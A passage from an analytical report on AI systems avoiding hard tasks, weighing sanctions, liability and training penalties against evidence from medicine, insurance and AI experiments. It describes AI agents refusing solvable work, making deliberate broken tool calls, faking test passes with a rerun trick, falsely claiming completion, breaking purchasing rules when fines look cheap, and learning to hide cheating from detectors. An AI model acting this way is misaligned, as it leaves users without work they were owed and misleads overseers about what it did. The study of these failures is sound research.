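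But New York and Pennsylvania already adjusted their figures for risk, using more detailed clinical information than ordinary hospital billing records contain, and surgeons still became more selective. Dranove and colleagues give three possible reasons. A surgeon can see risks that the statistical model omits, such as the severity of a patient's diabetes when the record shows only the diagnosis. Less skilled surgeons may have a further reason to prefer healthy patients, whose outcomes depend less on the surgeon's skill. And surgeons may fear an unlucky year even if the adjustment is right on average. A surgeon whose 100 patients each have a 3% risk of dying will lose at least six, twice the expected number, about 8% of the time by chance alone.

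Better records would help with the first problem, but not the third. The records also have to distinguish illnesses patients already had from complications of the operation. Normand and Shahian point out that if a hospital's poor care causes pneumonia and the model treats it as an existing illness, the adjustment hides the hospital's mistake. Good risk adjustment reduces the penalty for accepting sick patients, but the evidence from these two states gives little reason to expect it to end avoidance by itself.

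### Penalizing failure and penalizing refusal

The report cards penalized deaths after surgery, while EMTALA penalizes turning patients away. Even a law that sets the same penalty for harm from failed attempts and harm from refusals can encourage an AI company to favor refusal, because failures are easier to detect. Suppose the company loses 2 points whenever a customer proves a loss, and customers can prove half of the losses from failed attempts but only 5% of those from refusals. On a hard case with *p* at 0.4, an attempt then earns −0.2 − (0.6 × 0.5 × 2) = −0.8 on average, and a refusal earns −0.1. The gain from refusing has risen from 0.2 to 0.7. To cancel that gain with a separate sanction, the authorities would have to impose more than 0.7/0.05 = 14 points for each refusal they caught, on top of the 2 points the company already loses.

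It would be cheaper to stop making companies pay when a competent attempt fails. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than it should have, so it owes nothing when a competent attempt at a hard case fails. If courts could apply that rule without error, the gain from refusing would return to 0.2 or less, and a sanction of about 4 would again be enough. In practice, a court that knows an attempt failed may be too quick to judge it careless, and companies that expect this will still prefer to decline hard cases.

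Another remedy is to measure results for the people who were turned away as well as those who were accepted. California and Wisconsin published death rates for everyone in hospital with a given illness, not only those who had a particular operation, so a hospital could not improve its figure just by withholding surgery. Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that these report cards changed who had surgery, and heart failure among heart attack patients fell by 0.6 percentage points relative to states without report cards. The comparison is weak because both states relied on less detailed records and California's programme took effect only in 1994, the last year of the study.

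For the system in the worked example, this change would reverse the ranking of the two policies. The success rate over all 100 cases is 75% if the system takes every case and 63% if it declines the hard ones. This measure is also flawed because it counts a refusal and a failure as equally bad. If a failure would harm a patient nine times as much as a success would help, the measure would reward attempts that a careful doctor would refuse.

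## Whether a sanction changes what a model does next

A surgeon who pays a fine remembers it and may treat the next patient differently to avoid another. A language model doesn't remember this way, because its weights normally stay fixed while it is in use and a new conversation starts without any trace of earlier ones unless the software supplies notes from them. A sanction could still change what the model does if someone tells the running agent (a model that carries out a task step by step, using tools) about the sanction, if the developer retrains the weights in response, or if the company changes how it builds and sells the system.

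### Whether agents respond to legal incentives

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that the law will have to sanction AI agents directly. They compare an agent to a shop employee who commits a murder. The retailer might have screened its staff better, but only the employee could prevent the murder simply by not committing it. Likewise, the people who build and use AI agents cannot predict or check every decision an agent makes.

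They expect sanctions to work because agents already adapt to obstacles and costs. If a tool fails, an agent tries another, and if the computer is too slow, it moves the work elsewhere. A fine would be another cost, and a lost permission another obstacle. They think a sanction can work as long as the agent learns of it while working and it interferes with the agent's goals, even if the agent has no training on the law or respect for it.

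For skeptics, Arbel and colleagues built an interactive simulation that shows how real language models respond as legal incentives change. Their article describes it in two sentences and gives no results. Such a simulation can show that a model takes stated payoffs into account, even in a situation it probably didn't encounter in training, but not that an agent behaves differently a week after a real penalty or would make the same choice in real work.

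In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual penalties would deter AI agents. Fines, prison and disgrace deter people because people value money, freedom and reputation, which AI agents do not value by default. Developers could try to make agents value these things, but Kolt warns that this could backfire. An agent with its own money to protect would have a conflict of interest with the person it works for, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off.

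Kolt also argues that AI agents often cause harm through lack of competence, which a penalty can't fix. This objection is weaker for hard-case avoidance, because the penalty only has to get the system to try. A system with a success probability *p* of 0.4 would succeed at two in five hard cases if it tried them.

The two sides disagree less about how agents work than about whether to give them assets they could lose. Arbel and colleagues argue that almost any long-term goal takes money and computing power, so an agent that controls these resources will protect them even if it doesn't value them for their own sake. They therefore propose "algorithmic corporations", owned by humans and run by AI agents, with assets that a court could seize. Corporations that kept paying damages would also run out of money and disappear, so those that remained could behave better on average even if no agent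 ever responded to a threat.

A coding assistant that works on one failing test and then stops has no such resources and no goal beyond the task. A fine on its maker doesn't make the repair harder, so even on Arbel and colleagues' account the assistant has no reason to respond to it. An agent that ran an online shop for a year might have a reason, but it would be closer to the kind of agent Kolt warns against creating.

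*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as a broken feedback loop. People learn the law, act, bear the consequences and adjust. Parents complete this loop for a child, and directors and employees complete it for a corporation. When an AI agent causes harm, a person or company is held liable afterwards, but developers do not systematically retrain models on the legal consequences of the models' actions. A later sanction therefore has "no demonstrated effect on the AI agent's next act". The quotation describes a lack of evidence, and the paper calls it an open question whether agents adjust to consequences.

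The proposed remedy is software that checks each of an agent's actions against the relevant legal terms and blocks any that break them. This would work better against forbidden actions than against avoidance, because it can stop a payment but has nothing to block when an assistant never attempts a repair.

### What agents did when they faced penalties

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules*, tested deterrence by having twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The prompt told the assistant to watch costs and described an environmental rule on purchases over $1,000. The cheapest supplier with the required certificate charged $5,200 for printer toner, and the cheapest without it charged $2,800 and delivered sooner. They varied the wording of the rule, the size of the fine and the likelihood of an audit.

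When the prompt said the rule "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models always complied. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell in seven models and stayed at 100% in the other five, although the paper's introduction says penalty information reduced it in all twelve. Gemini 3 Flash dropped from 100% to 34%, Gemma 4 from 100% to 48% and GLM 4.7 Flash from 83% to 62%. The remaining four models whose compliance fell dropped by 4 to 12 points.

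Breaking the rule saved $2,400, so a fine of that size could offset the saving only if the company were certain to be caught. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to a study of daycare centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. So some agents do respond to legal payoffs they have only read about, as Arbel and colleagues predict, but these agents were less likely to obey a rule with a weak sanction than a rule with no sanction.

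Stronger sanctions may work better on some models. One version of the prompt mentioned the regulation without a command or a fine. Another described compliance as optional but included a likely audit and a $7,200 fine. Eight models complied more often under the second version despite its more permissive wording, with Mistral Small's compliance rising from 72% to 100%. Gemini's compliance fell from 40% to 18%, even though the expected fine far exceeded the saving. Because the wording and the fine changed together, these figures do not isolate the effect of the fine.

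The fine in this experiment was also only a threat, and the company would have paid it. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a test in which agents actually received penalties. Each player chose how many tokens to contribute over several rounds, and in one version players could punish one another. Being able to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens, but lowered AI agents' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model.

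Part of the explanation may be that some agents punished generous players more than selfish ones, which gives nobody a reason to contribute. The 32-billion-parameter model tended to punish low contributors instead, but its contributions did not rise either. The agents also hardly retaliated, as the amount of punishment an agent received in one round had almost no correlation with the amount it imposed in the next.

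Agents may also avoid sanctions by joining groups that don't impose them. *PAVE* (2026) describes a 2025 study that let agents choose between a group that punished free-riders and one that did not. Models trained for reasoning systematically chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents joined the group with punishment and cooperated.

### Penalties in a prompt and penalties in training

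None of these experiments tested whether a penalty changes an agent's willingness to attempt a hard case. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) comes closest. It tested 11 leading models on questions from school mathematics (GSM8K), medical exams (MedQA) and graduate-level science (GPQA). In the prompt, the models were allowed to abstain and instructed to maximize their expected score. A right answer earned one point, and a wrong one lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points.

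Under the threshold rule, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 50% at a penalty of 1, or 99% at a penalty of 100. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions at every penalty and got more than 10% wrong. A model that answers every question and gets 10% wrong averages 0.8 points at a penalty of 1 and −9.1 at a penalty of 100, while one that always abstains scores zero. Models trained to reason at length did no better.

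*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* and *I-CALM*, both from 2026, found that models were similarly insensitive to stated penalties. However, Mohamadi and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may respond more to them.

The researchers then put the penalty into the training reward, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. A right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer received a fixed penalty. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones.

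Larger penalties made training less predictable. At a penalty of 10, the model was declining 97% of the easy puzzles after about 80 training steps but only 10% by step 300, when it was still declining more than 95% of the hard ones. At a penalty of 20, it ended up declining everything, as Granite did in Jha and colleagues' experiments.

In the revised paper, Mohamadi and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B on hard mathematics problems. Some figures below come from subtracting others.

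| Penalty for a wrong answer in training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 89 | 11.4 | about 0 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.25 | about 6 |
| 10 | about 63 | 2.75 | 34.4 |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removed about five wrong answers per 100 problems and lost only one right answer. Raising it to 10 removed another 3.5 wrong answers but lost about 25 right ones. The model declined 28 more problems, roughly seven in eight of which the version trained with a penalty of 1 would have solved. That trade is sensible if a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a right one does good. But for a programmer who can discard a bad answer in a minute, the higher penalty has made the model avoid hard cases unnecessarily.

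These results suggest that a penalty works far better in training than in a prompt, but the comparison is not exact, because the trained models were much smaller than the 11 that received only prompts. To compare the two more directly, the researchers used the same mathematics problems to train a single model with penalties that varied from 0 to 10, and stated the current penalty in each prompt. Even though the model had been trained with these penalties, its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points as the stated penalty increased, compared with 34 points across the models trained separately on each penalty.

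All of these penalties were for wrong answers, whereas a sanction for hard-case avoidance would penalize refusals. The 11 models already answered almost everything and kept doing so under a stated penalty, which leaves open whether a stated penalty would stop a model from refusing. In the informal free-skip experiment, by contrast, chatbots declined some puzzles even though they gained nothing by it. A direct test would take a model that often gives up on tasks it could finish, tell it that giving up carries a fine, and count how many more tasks it completes.

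The experiment by Liang and colleagues is the direct evidence for training: penalizing refusals made the model decline fewer answerable questions. Mohamadi and colleagues leave penalties for unnecessary abstention to future work.

### Sanctions on the company

Sanctions can deter a company because it has money to lose and keeps records of past penalties that its employees read. Existing law also holds companies responsible for their AI systems. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible.

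Shavell's criteria, such as whether anyone is likely to sue, apply to an AI company as to any other, but whether the model's behaviour changes depends on how the company responds to the sanction. The cheapest response is to add an instruction to the prompt. The purchasing experiment suggests that this can work, since most models followed a plainly worded rule every time. A company fined for unjustified refusals could therefore tell its coding assistant to attempt any repair that the user can test and discard, though it would probably do better to leave the fine out of the instruction.

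An instruction has weaknesses, however. Okamoto and colleagues found large compliance failures in their experiment when a manager asked the assistant to save money or an employee cited a deadline. Checking whether a supplier has a certificate is also easier than judging whether a case is worth attempting. If the assistant misjudges its chance of success or the harm from failure, the instruction could lead to more refusals or more reckless attempts than the company intended.

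### Copies, new names and suspended licences

Sanctioning an agent directly requires knowing which agent to sanction. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna takes the blame for everything Betty does, punishment gives Betty no reason to behave, unless she cares what happens to Anna. Similarly, a copy of a model that declined a repair in March has usually finished its work long before a court acts. Punishing another copy in October could deter the first copy only if the punishment would damage the first copy's goals.

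Copies of a model may share goals, in which case the law should treat them as one agent, or each may pursue only its current task. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law must draw its boundaries around groups of AI systems with shared goals, and that these groups may not match a model, a conversation or a set of cooperating copies. A sanction on the company avoids most of this difficulty because the court only needs to establish whose system declined the case. That can still be hard when several companies' models worked on the case together.

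Suspending a model is unusually powerful because all its copies share the same weights. When a regulator suspends a surgeon, other surgeons with the same habits keep working. If it suspends a model's licence and the developer runs all the copies, every copy stops at once.

But suspension also stops the system's useful work. In the worked example, the system that declines hard cases still succeeds at 63 of the 70 easy ones. Suppose it handles 100 cases a month for programmers who lose 0.1 points from each failure. Its work is then worth 62.3 points a month to them, and getting it to attempt the hard cases would add 10.2. If they have no substitute, they need just over six months to make up the loss from a one-month suspension that fixes the problem. A regulator could reduce that loss by suspending the system only for the kinds of work it avoids.

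A developer could also withdraw a suspended model and release a slightly altered version under a new name. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes extending a ban to a model's existing descendants unless the developer shows that they are much safer and sufficiently different. Large data centres might have to scan for weights similar to those of a banned model. The author concedes that any boundary between model families would be arbitrary.

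For hard-case avoidance, comparing models' behaviour would be more useful than comparing their weights, because models with very different weights may refuse the same cases and a small change to the weights may end the avoidance. A regulator could attach the sanction to the company and require any replacement model to attempt a fixed share of a secret set of hard but worthwhile cases. This requirement would not reach copies outside the company's control. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own scheme, where someone could run an unregistered copy of a model with freely available weights on private hardware, and other participants could only refuse to deal with it.

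### When a sanction becomes a training signal

A sanction is no longer distinct from training when a developer turns it into a reward. In the earlier example, a 4-point sanction with a 5% chance of detection was equivalent on average to a refusal penalty of 0.2, which the developer could apply in the next training run.

A judgment about one refused repair gives the developer one example, and training on it takes more work than changing one number. The developer has to reconstruct the task so that the model can attempt it many times, find similar tasks, and write a scoring program that recognizes an honest attempt. Adding the text of the judgment to the training data would teach the model that the company paid a fine, but it would not reward the model for attempting such cases. The weak effect of stated penalties is a reason not to rely on this approach.

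The delay also matters. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases a day and wrongly declines 3,000 of them. If the developer retrains it on users' reactions every five hours, as Cursor has done with its coding agent, the system wrongly declines 625 cases before the first correction. If the correction comes from a lawsuit two years later, it wrongly declines about 2.2 million. By then, the company may no longer sell the model. Filing a lawsuit can itself take months. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents, including one about four months earlier, in July.

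A late sanction can still improve the successor model if the developer keeps the reconstructed cases as a permanent test. The threat of a sanction can also change a model's behaviour, even if no fine is ever paid, because a developer that expects fines for unjustified refusals has a reason to train against such refusals before releasing the model. But the developer's incentive is then to reduce the refusals that a regulator is likely to detect.

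## Whether training pressure moves avoidance into less visible forms

A developer who trains only against the refusals that a regulator counts may end up with a system that avoids hard cases in other ways. Sceptics raise this objection to training against avoidance in general. They claim that a penalty removes the measured form of avoidance, but that avoiding a hard case still earns more reward than attempting it, so the system shifts to a form that nobody measures.

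Suppose that in the worked example the developer subtracts 0.5 points for each refusal, but the scoring program gives a clarifying question 0 points because it is neither a success nor a failure.

| Response to a hard case | Reward before the penalty | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −0.5 |
| Unnecessary question | 0 | 0 |
| Honest attempt | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The penalty makes refusing worse than attempting, but an unnecessary question still scores higher than both. If the system asks an unnecessary question in all 30 hard cases, its refusals fall from 30 to zero and its users are no better off. Refusals would also fall to zero if the system attempted all 30, but it would solve 12 of them. A developer who counts only refusals can't distinguish these outcomes, and so also needs to count the hard cases the system solves.

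Training can move avoidance only into behaviour that the model already sometimes produces. Granite, for example, could not learn to abstain on mathematics problems where it almost never said "I don't know". Coding assistants often ask questions, so questions can easily replace refusals.

### Cursor's coding agent

The best-documented case of avoidance in forms that the reward failed to penalize comes from Cursor's coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains the model partly on the reactions of real users. The company deploys a version of the model, collects billions of tokens from its interactions with users, and converts the users' responses into rewards. It then adjusts the weights and tests the new version before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours.

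Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, which imitate a computer much better than they imitate the person using it. Training on real users avoids that problem, but it creates more opportunities for reward hacking. Any error in how Cursor collects the data or turns it into a score can reward the wrong behaviour.

Composer reads files and runs commands by making tool calls. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so a broken call never earned a negative reward, but a failed attempt could. Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues describe this as deliberate, but reinforcement could produce the same pattern without intention, because on hard tasks it discouraged many honest attempts and no broken calls.

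Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as negative. Jackson and colleagues do not give the reward values, but the worked example shows why the fix should help. If a discarded broken call is worth 0 points, like a refusal, it scores higher than an honest attempt, which is worth −0.2. If the broken call counts as a failure, it is worth −1, and an honest attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success.

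Composer also avoided risky changes to users' code. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk in the reward function, which they do not explain, kept this incentive from reversing. Without a fix, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the rate. It couldn't penalize every question, because it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous.

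Avoidance may have shifted from broken calls to questions once Cursor penalized the calls, as the sceptics predict. Jackson and colleagues call the second case a subtler version of the first, but they do not say which happened earlier or that fixing one caused the other. The two flaws were in different parts of the scoring, so each could have arisen independently.

The editing rate stopped falling after the second repair, which is some evidence against the sceptics. However, the rate also counts small, safe edits, so a steady rate does not show that Composer had returned to the risky ones. In a comparison of versions of Composer 1.5, the new training method increased the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Those results would be surprising if Composer had switched to worthless edits. But the figures come from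 the company, and they describe the training method as a whole, not the effect of either repair.

Jackson and colleagues also argue that real users are harder to cheat than a simulated test because they want working code, and that each attempt at reward hacking becomes a kind of bug report. This is plausible when a tool call visibly fails, but less so when the assistant hides an intermittent fault by making the test rerun. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and by then the user has probably seen only passing tests.

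### Selection within a difficulty group

Even under a risk-equalizing reward adjustment, avoidance can continue within a group of cases that the scoring program treats as equally hard. Suppose the 30 hard cases, with an average *p* of 0.4, consist of 15 at 0.6 and 15 at 0.2. The scoring program treats them all as one group and subtracts the group's expected reward of −0.2 from every result.

| | Easier half | Harder half |
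|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average reward before equalization | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Average payment after equalization | +0.4 | −0.4 |

A system that can tell the halves apart still gains by taking the easier half and declining the harder half. It now earns 6 points from the easier half instead of 3, although its skill hasn't changed. It also succeeds at 60% of the hard cases it takes, when the developer expected 40%. The developer may conclude that the system handles difficult work unusually well, when it is leaving the most difficult work undone.

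Equalization still reduces the loss from taking a case in the harder half from 0.6 points to 0.4. A fee of just over 0.4 points per accepted case would make those cases worth taking, but that is eight times the 0.05 that was enough when all the hard cases had the same *p*. If the two halves had closer values of *p*, at 0.45 and 0.35, a fee of just over 0.1 would be enough.

This kind of selection can add more points in hard groups than in easy ones. In a group with an average *p* of 0.9, no case can be more than 0.1 above the average, so selection can add at most 0.2 points per case. In a group with an average of 0.4, a case can be up to 0.6 above the average, so selection can add up to 1.2 points.

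### What Medicare insurers did after 2004

American health insurers responded similarly to better risk adjustment. People covered by Medicare can stay in the traditional public programme or join a private Medicare Advantage plan, which the government pays a fixed amount per member. Plans must accept everyone in their area, but they can influence who applies, for example through advertising or extra benefits such as gym membership.

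Before 2004, Medicare's payments to private plans depended mainly on characteristics such as age and sex, which explained only about 1% of the variation in people's costs. Plans attracted healthier people, and the government overpaid for them. In 2004, Medicare began phasing in a formula with about seventy disease categories, which explained 11% of the variation. Earlier research suggested that insurers could predict at least 20% to 25%, so they could still select people likely to cost less than the formula predicted.

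Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2014), in *How Does Risk Selection Respond to Risk Adjustment?*, studied the change using a survey of about 11,000 Medicare members a year from 1994 to 2006, linked to official records. Private plans did not report their members' costs, so the researchers looked at people who had spent a full year in the traditional programme, where their costs and diagnoses were recorded. They compared those who then joined a private plan with those who stayed, and measured how the difference between the two groups changed after 2003.

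| People who joined a private plan, compared with those who stayed | Before the new formula | Change under the new formula |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score (average about 1.1) | 0.305 lower | 0.106 higher |
| Medicare spending in the previous year | $2,847 lower | $173 lower, not statistically significant |
| Spending compared with others at the same risk score | About the same | More than $1,200 lower |

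The new members looked sicker on paper, as the formula's designers would have hoped, but they cost no more than earlier members. Within each level of risk, plans were now enrolling people who cost less than the formula predicted.

Brown and colleagues illustrate the incentive with a healthy person who costs 5, a cancer patient in remission who costs 6, and a cancer patient having chemotherapy who costs 13. Without risk adjustment, a plan receives the average cost of 8 for each person, so it recruits the healthy person and the government overpays by 3. With risk adjustment, the plan receives 5 for the healthy person and 9.5 for either cancer patient, so it recruits the patient in remission and the overpayment rises to 3.5. If the two cancer patients had cost 7 and 12, the overpayment would have fallen to 2.5. Whether risk adjustment saves money therefore depends on how much costs vary within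 each category, just as the selection of hard cases depends on how much *p* varies within the group.

One real category combined breast, prostate and colorectal cancer. Most women in it had breast cancer, which cost about $1,900 less per year to treat than prostate cancer. After the formula changed, women in this category became more likely to join private plans, but men did not. The researchers could not establish how the plans attracted profitable members, but they consider targeted advertising likely.

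To estimate the effect on overpayment, the researchers used death rates in place of the missing cost records. They estimated that selection increased the overpayment by $317 per member per year. The government also raised payments to all plans in those years, and with those raises included, the increase was between $736 and $988. These estimates are rough, and the published abstract concludes more cautiously that there was "no evidence that overpayments were on net reduced".

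Evidence from later years is mixed. Brown and colleagues cite one analysis of 2007 and 2008 that found nearly the same degree of selection and another that found less. By then, the government was paying plans 13% to 14% more than traditional coverage would have cost, even before accounting for any selection. This gave plans a reason to take almost anyone, as a large acceptance fee would for an AI system. Their membership grew by 63% between 2006 and 2010. Risk adjustment can be worthwhile even when selection continues. Using a model of how insurers set prices, the economist Timothy Layton estimated that it made people better off by more than $600 each per year.

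### Thin effort and false claims of completion

An assistant can also accept a hard case, do little of the work and report success. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the magazine Fortune about a user who gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 80 files to check and repair (Nolan, 2026, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*). According to Russell, the agent said it had finished all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. The account is secondhand, and the article does not identify the user or include a record of the session. It also isn't clear that the files were hard, since the agent may have skipped them because the job was long.

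OpenAI's account of its coding agent, Codex, is closer to hard-case avoidance. Nolan reports that in 2025 the company acknowledged that Codex sometimes falsely claimed to have completed "extremely difficult or impossible software engineering tasks". In one example, a user had asked it to change code that did not exist. OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate this fault, although the article doesn't say how often it occurred. When a task was impossible, Codex should have declined it, but falsely claimed to have completed it instead.

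Another complaint from 2026 rests on many more records but probably has a different cause. Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analysed more than 6,800 coding sessions with Claude Code. According to TechRadar, automatic checks flagged cases in which the agent gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission, and the number of flagged cases rose from zero in early March to about ten a day. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that Laurenzo also complained that the agent claimed to have completed tasks when it had not.

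Anthropic, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced users' complaints to three changes in the software around the model. On 4 March it reduced the default amount of reasoning from high to medium. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. On 16 April it told the agent to keep its messages short, which lowered the score on one test by 3%. Anthropic had reversed or repaired all three by 20 April. None of them changed the reward used in training, so this episode is poor evidence that training taught the agent to avoid work. Anthropic's explanation may be incomplete, because Laurenzo dated the decline to February, before the first change.

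#### How common false reports are

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) provides better evidence of how often agents misreport their work. Yang, He and colleagues randomly sampled coding sessions from public software projects and checked 435 of the agents' reports against the records of what the agents had done. They found that 162 of the reports (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence.

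In a separate set of 339 such claims, which the agents had admitted after users challenged them, 69% overstated the success of the work. In many of these cases, the agent had done real work. In one session, the agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent its changes to the wrong place. Another agent tested a plugin in isolation with a simulated client and said the plugin should start normally, but it froze when the user tried it.

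Yang and colleagues' results show that a developer who rewards an agent for reporting success will often reward it for something it hasn't achieved. The 37% figure isn't an estimate of hard-case avoidance, though, because they did not measure how difficult the tasks were and counted honest mistakes the same as claims made to hide skipped work.

A larger study found a trend that resembles displacement. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions and identified about 16,000 episodes in which a user corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. The rate of these episodes fell over time, but agents' inaccurate reports about their own work made up a growing share of them, averaging 23% over the whole period.

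The number of inaccurate reports can fall even as their share rises. If episodes fell from 100 to 60 while the share of inaccurate reports rose from 20% to 25%, inaccurate reports would fall from 20 to 15. The share was higher for agents that run from a command line (27%) than for those in a code editor (20%), and most of the command-line sessions date from 2026, which could explain part of the trend. Tang and colleagues observed users' conversations but not how developers had trained the agents, so their study cannot show that penalties for other faults caused the change.

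#### Why a fake can earn more than an honest attempt

The rerun trick, which passes 96% of the time when the scoring program runs the test 100 times, shows how a reward can favour fake repairs. On a hard case with *p* at 0.4, the assistant could behave in three ways:

| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Attempt the repair and admit any failure | −0.20 |
| Use the trick without attempting the repair | +0.92 |
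| Attempt the repair and use the trick if it fails | +0.95 |

The trick scores far higher than a refusal even when refusals aren't penalized. So a developer who finds fake repairs after adding a refusal penalty can't assume the penalty caused them. A real attempt adds only 0.03 points once the trick is available, so even a small penalty on long answers would make skipping the attempt score higher.

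Developers do apply this kind of pressure. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon who works on AI agents, told Fortune that the human reviewers who grade models' answers had favoured long ones, which are expensive to produce. He said developers then rewarded brevity to control costs, and that too much of this pressure can lead a model to do less than the user asked. This is an expert's explanation rather than a measured effect, but it is consistent with the arithmetic.

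Penalising refusals can lead a system to fake repairs in cases that are almost impossible. Suppose *p* is 0.05 and a cruder trick passes 30% of the time. The trick alone earns −0.4 on average, an honest attempt −0.9, and attempting the repair before using the trick −0.33. Without a penalty, refusing is the best choice because it earns 0. With a penalty of 0.5, refusing earns −0.5, and both ways of faking beat it. The sceptics' prediction then comes true, and the user is worse off than before, because after a refusal the user at least knows that the work still needs doing.

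### When training corrects avoidance and when it moves it

In other experiments, a penalty led to real attempts. In Abstain-R1, a refusal penalty of 0.5 produced 11 more right answers per 100 answerable questions and only about two more wrong ones. If the model had replaced its refusals with careless guesses, most of the additional answers would have been wrong. Avoidance could not easily shift into a less visible form in that experiment because the scoring program checked whether every answer was correct, and low-effort answers to mathematics or medical questions are seldom right.

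Most programming jobs have no answer key, so a developer would need another way to catch false claims. Raising the penalty for a caught fake is often impractical. With the rerun trick, the penalty would have to exceed 49 points before admitting failure, which scores −1, became the better choice. A more thorough check works far better. Running the test 10,000 times instead of 100 would expose the trick about 98% of the time, and using it without attempting the repair would then earn −0.96.

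Yang and colleagues built an automatic detector that compares an agent's report with the record of its work. It caught 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. If 13% of fakes got past the detector, faking would earn −0.74, less than an honest attempt at any case with *p* above 0.13. This estimate assumes that training would not change which false claims the model makes. Yang and colleagues warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that penalties triggered by a detector can teach a model to conceal its cheating, and that including easier problems in training can reduce the cheating.

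Penalizing false claims can also lead agents to leave information out. An agent that reports almost nothing makes few false claims, but the user learns little about what it has done. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest scoring the report separately from the work. An evaluator would compare an overstated, an accurate and an overly cautious report on the same work. All three would receive the same credit for the work, but only the accurate one would receive full credit for reporting. Nobody has yet tested whether training on such scores makes agents more honest without making them less productive.

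A system is most likely to switch to another form of avoidance when only one form is penalized and the scoring program cannot recognize the others. The coding assistant working on the intermittent fault is in that position if its developer penalizes refusals, ignores unnecessary questions and runs the test only 100 times. Training is more likely to correct avoidance when the reward depends on whether the system solved the case, regardless of how it fails. Cursor's first repair was a step toward this because it counted a broken tool call as a failure instead of leaving it out of the score.

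The developer also has to let the system refuse cases it cannot solve without being penalized. KARL, the method from Gao and colleagues, does this by penalizing a refusal only when another attempt at the same question has succeeded. A model trained this way has less incentive to fake an answer to a question it cannot solve. This works only if the scoring program can recognize a real success, since if a fake answer passed, an honest refusal of the same question would be penalized as avoidance.

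## Who can detect unjustified avoidance, and who has reason to correct it

A regulator who sanctions avoidance and a developer who penalizes it in training both have to judge whether a refusal failed the user or was justified. An auditor who only counted refusals would give the highest score to a system that attempts everything, including tasks it should decline.

### Testing for both mistakes

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving agents pairs of nearly identical tasks, one to carry out and one to decline. The two differ by a single change to the instruction, the tools or the data. In one task, the user asks the agent to confirm that the approved version of draft privacy legislation dates from 2024 before writing a briefing on it. The agent should decline if the file is labelled 2024 but the official register lists 2025. Asking the user for clarification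 also counts as declining.

An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability *a* gets *a*(1 − *a*) of the pairs right, which is at most 25%. The researchers tested 17 models on 263 pairs.

| Model | Acted when it should (%) | Declined when it should (%) | Both right (%) |
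|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 65.4 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 59.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7 | 43.6 | 39.7 |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6 | 59.1 | 45.7 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest paired score and GPT-4o the lowest, at 33.0%. On average, the models were 21 percentage points better at acting when they should than at declining when they should. Only Opus 4.7 was better at declining.

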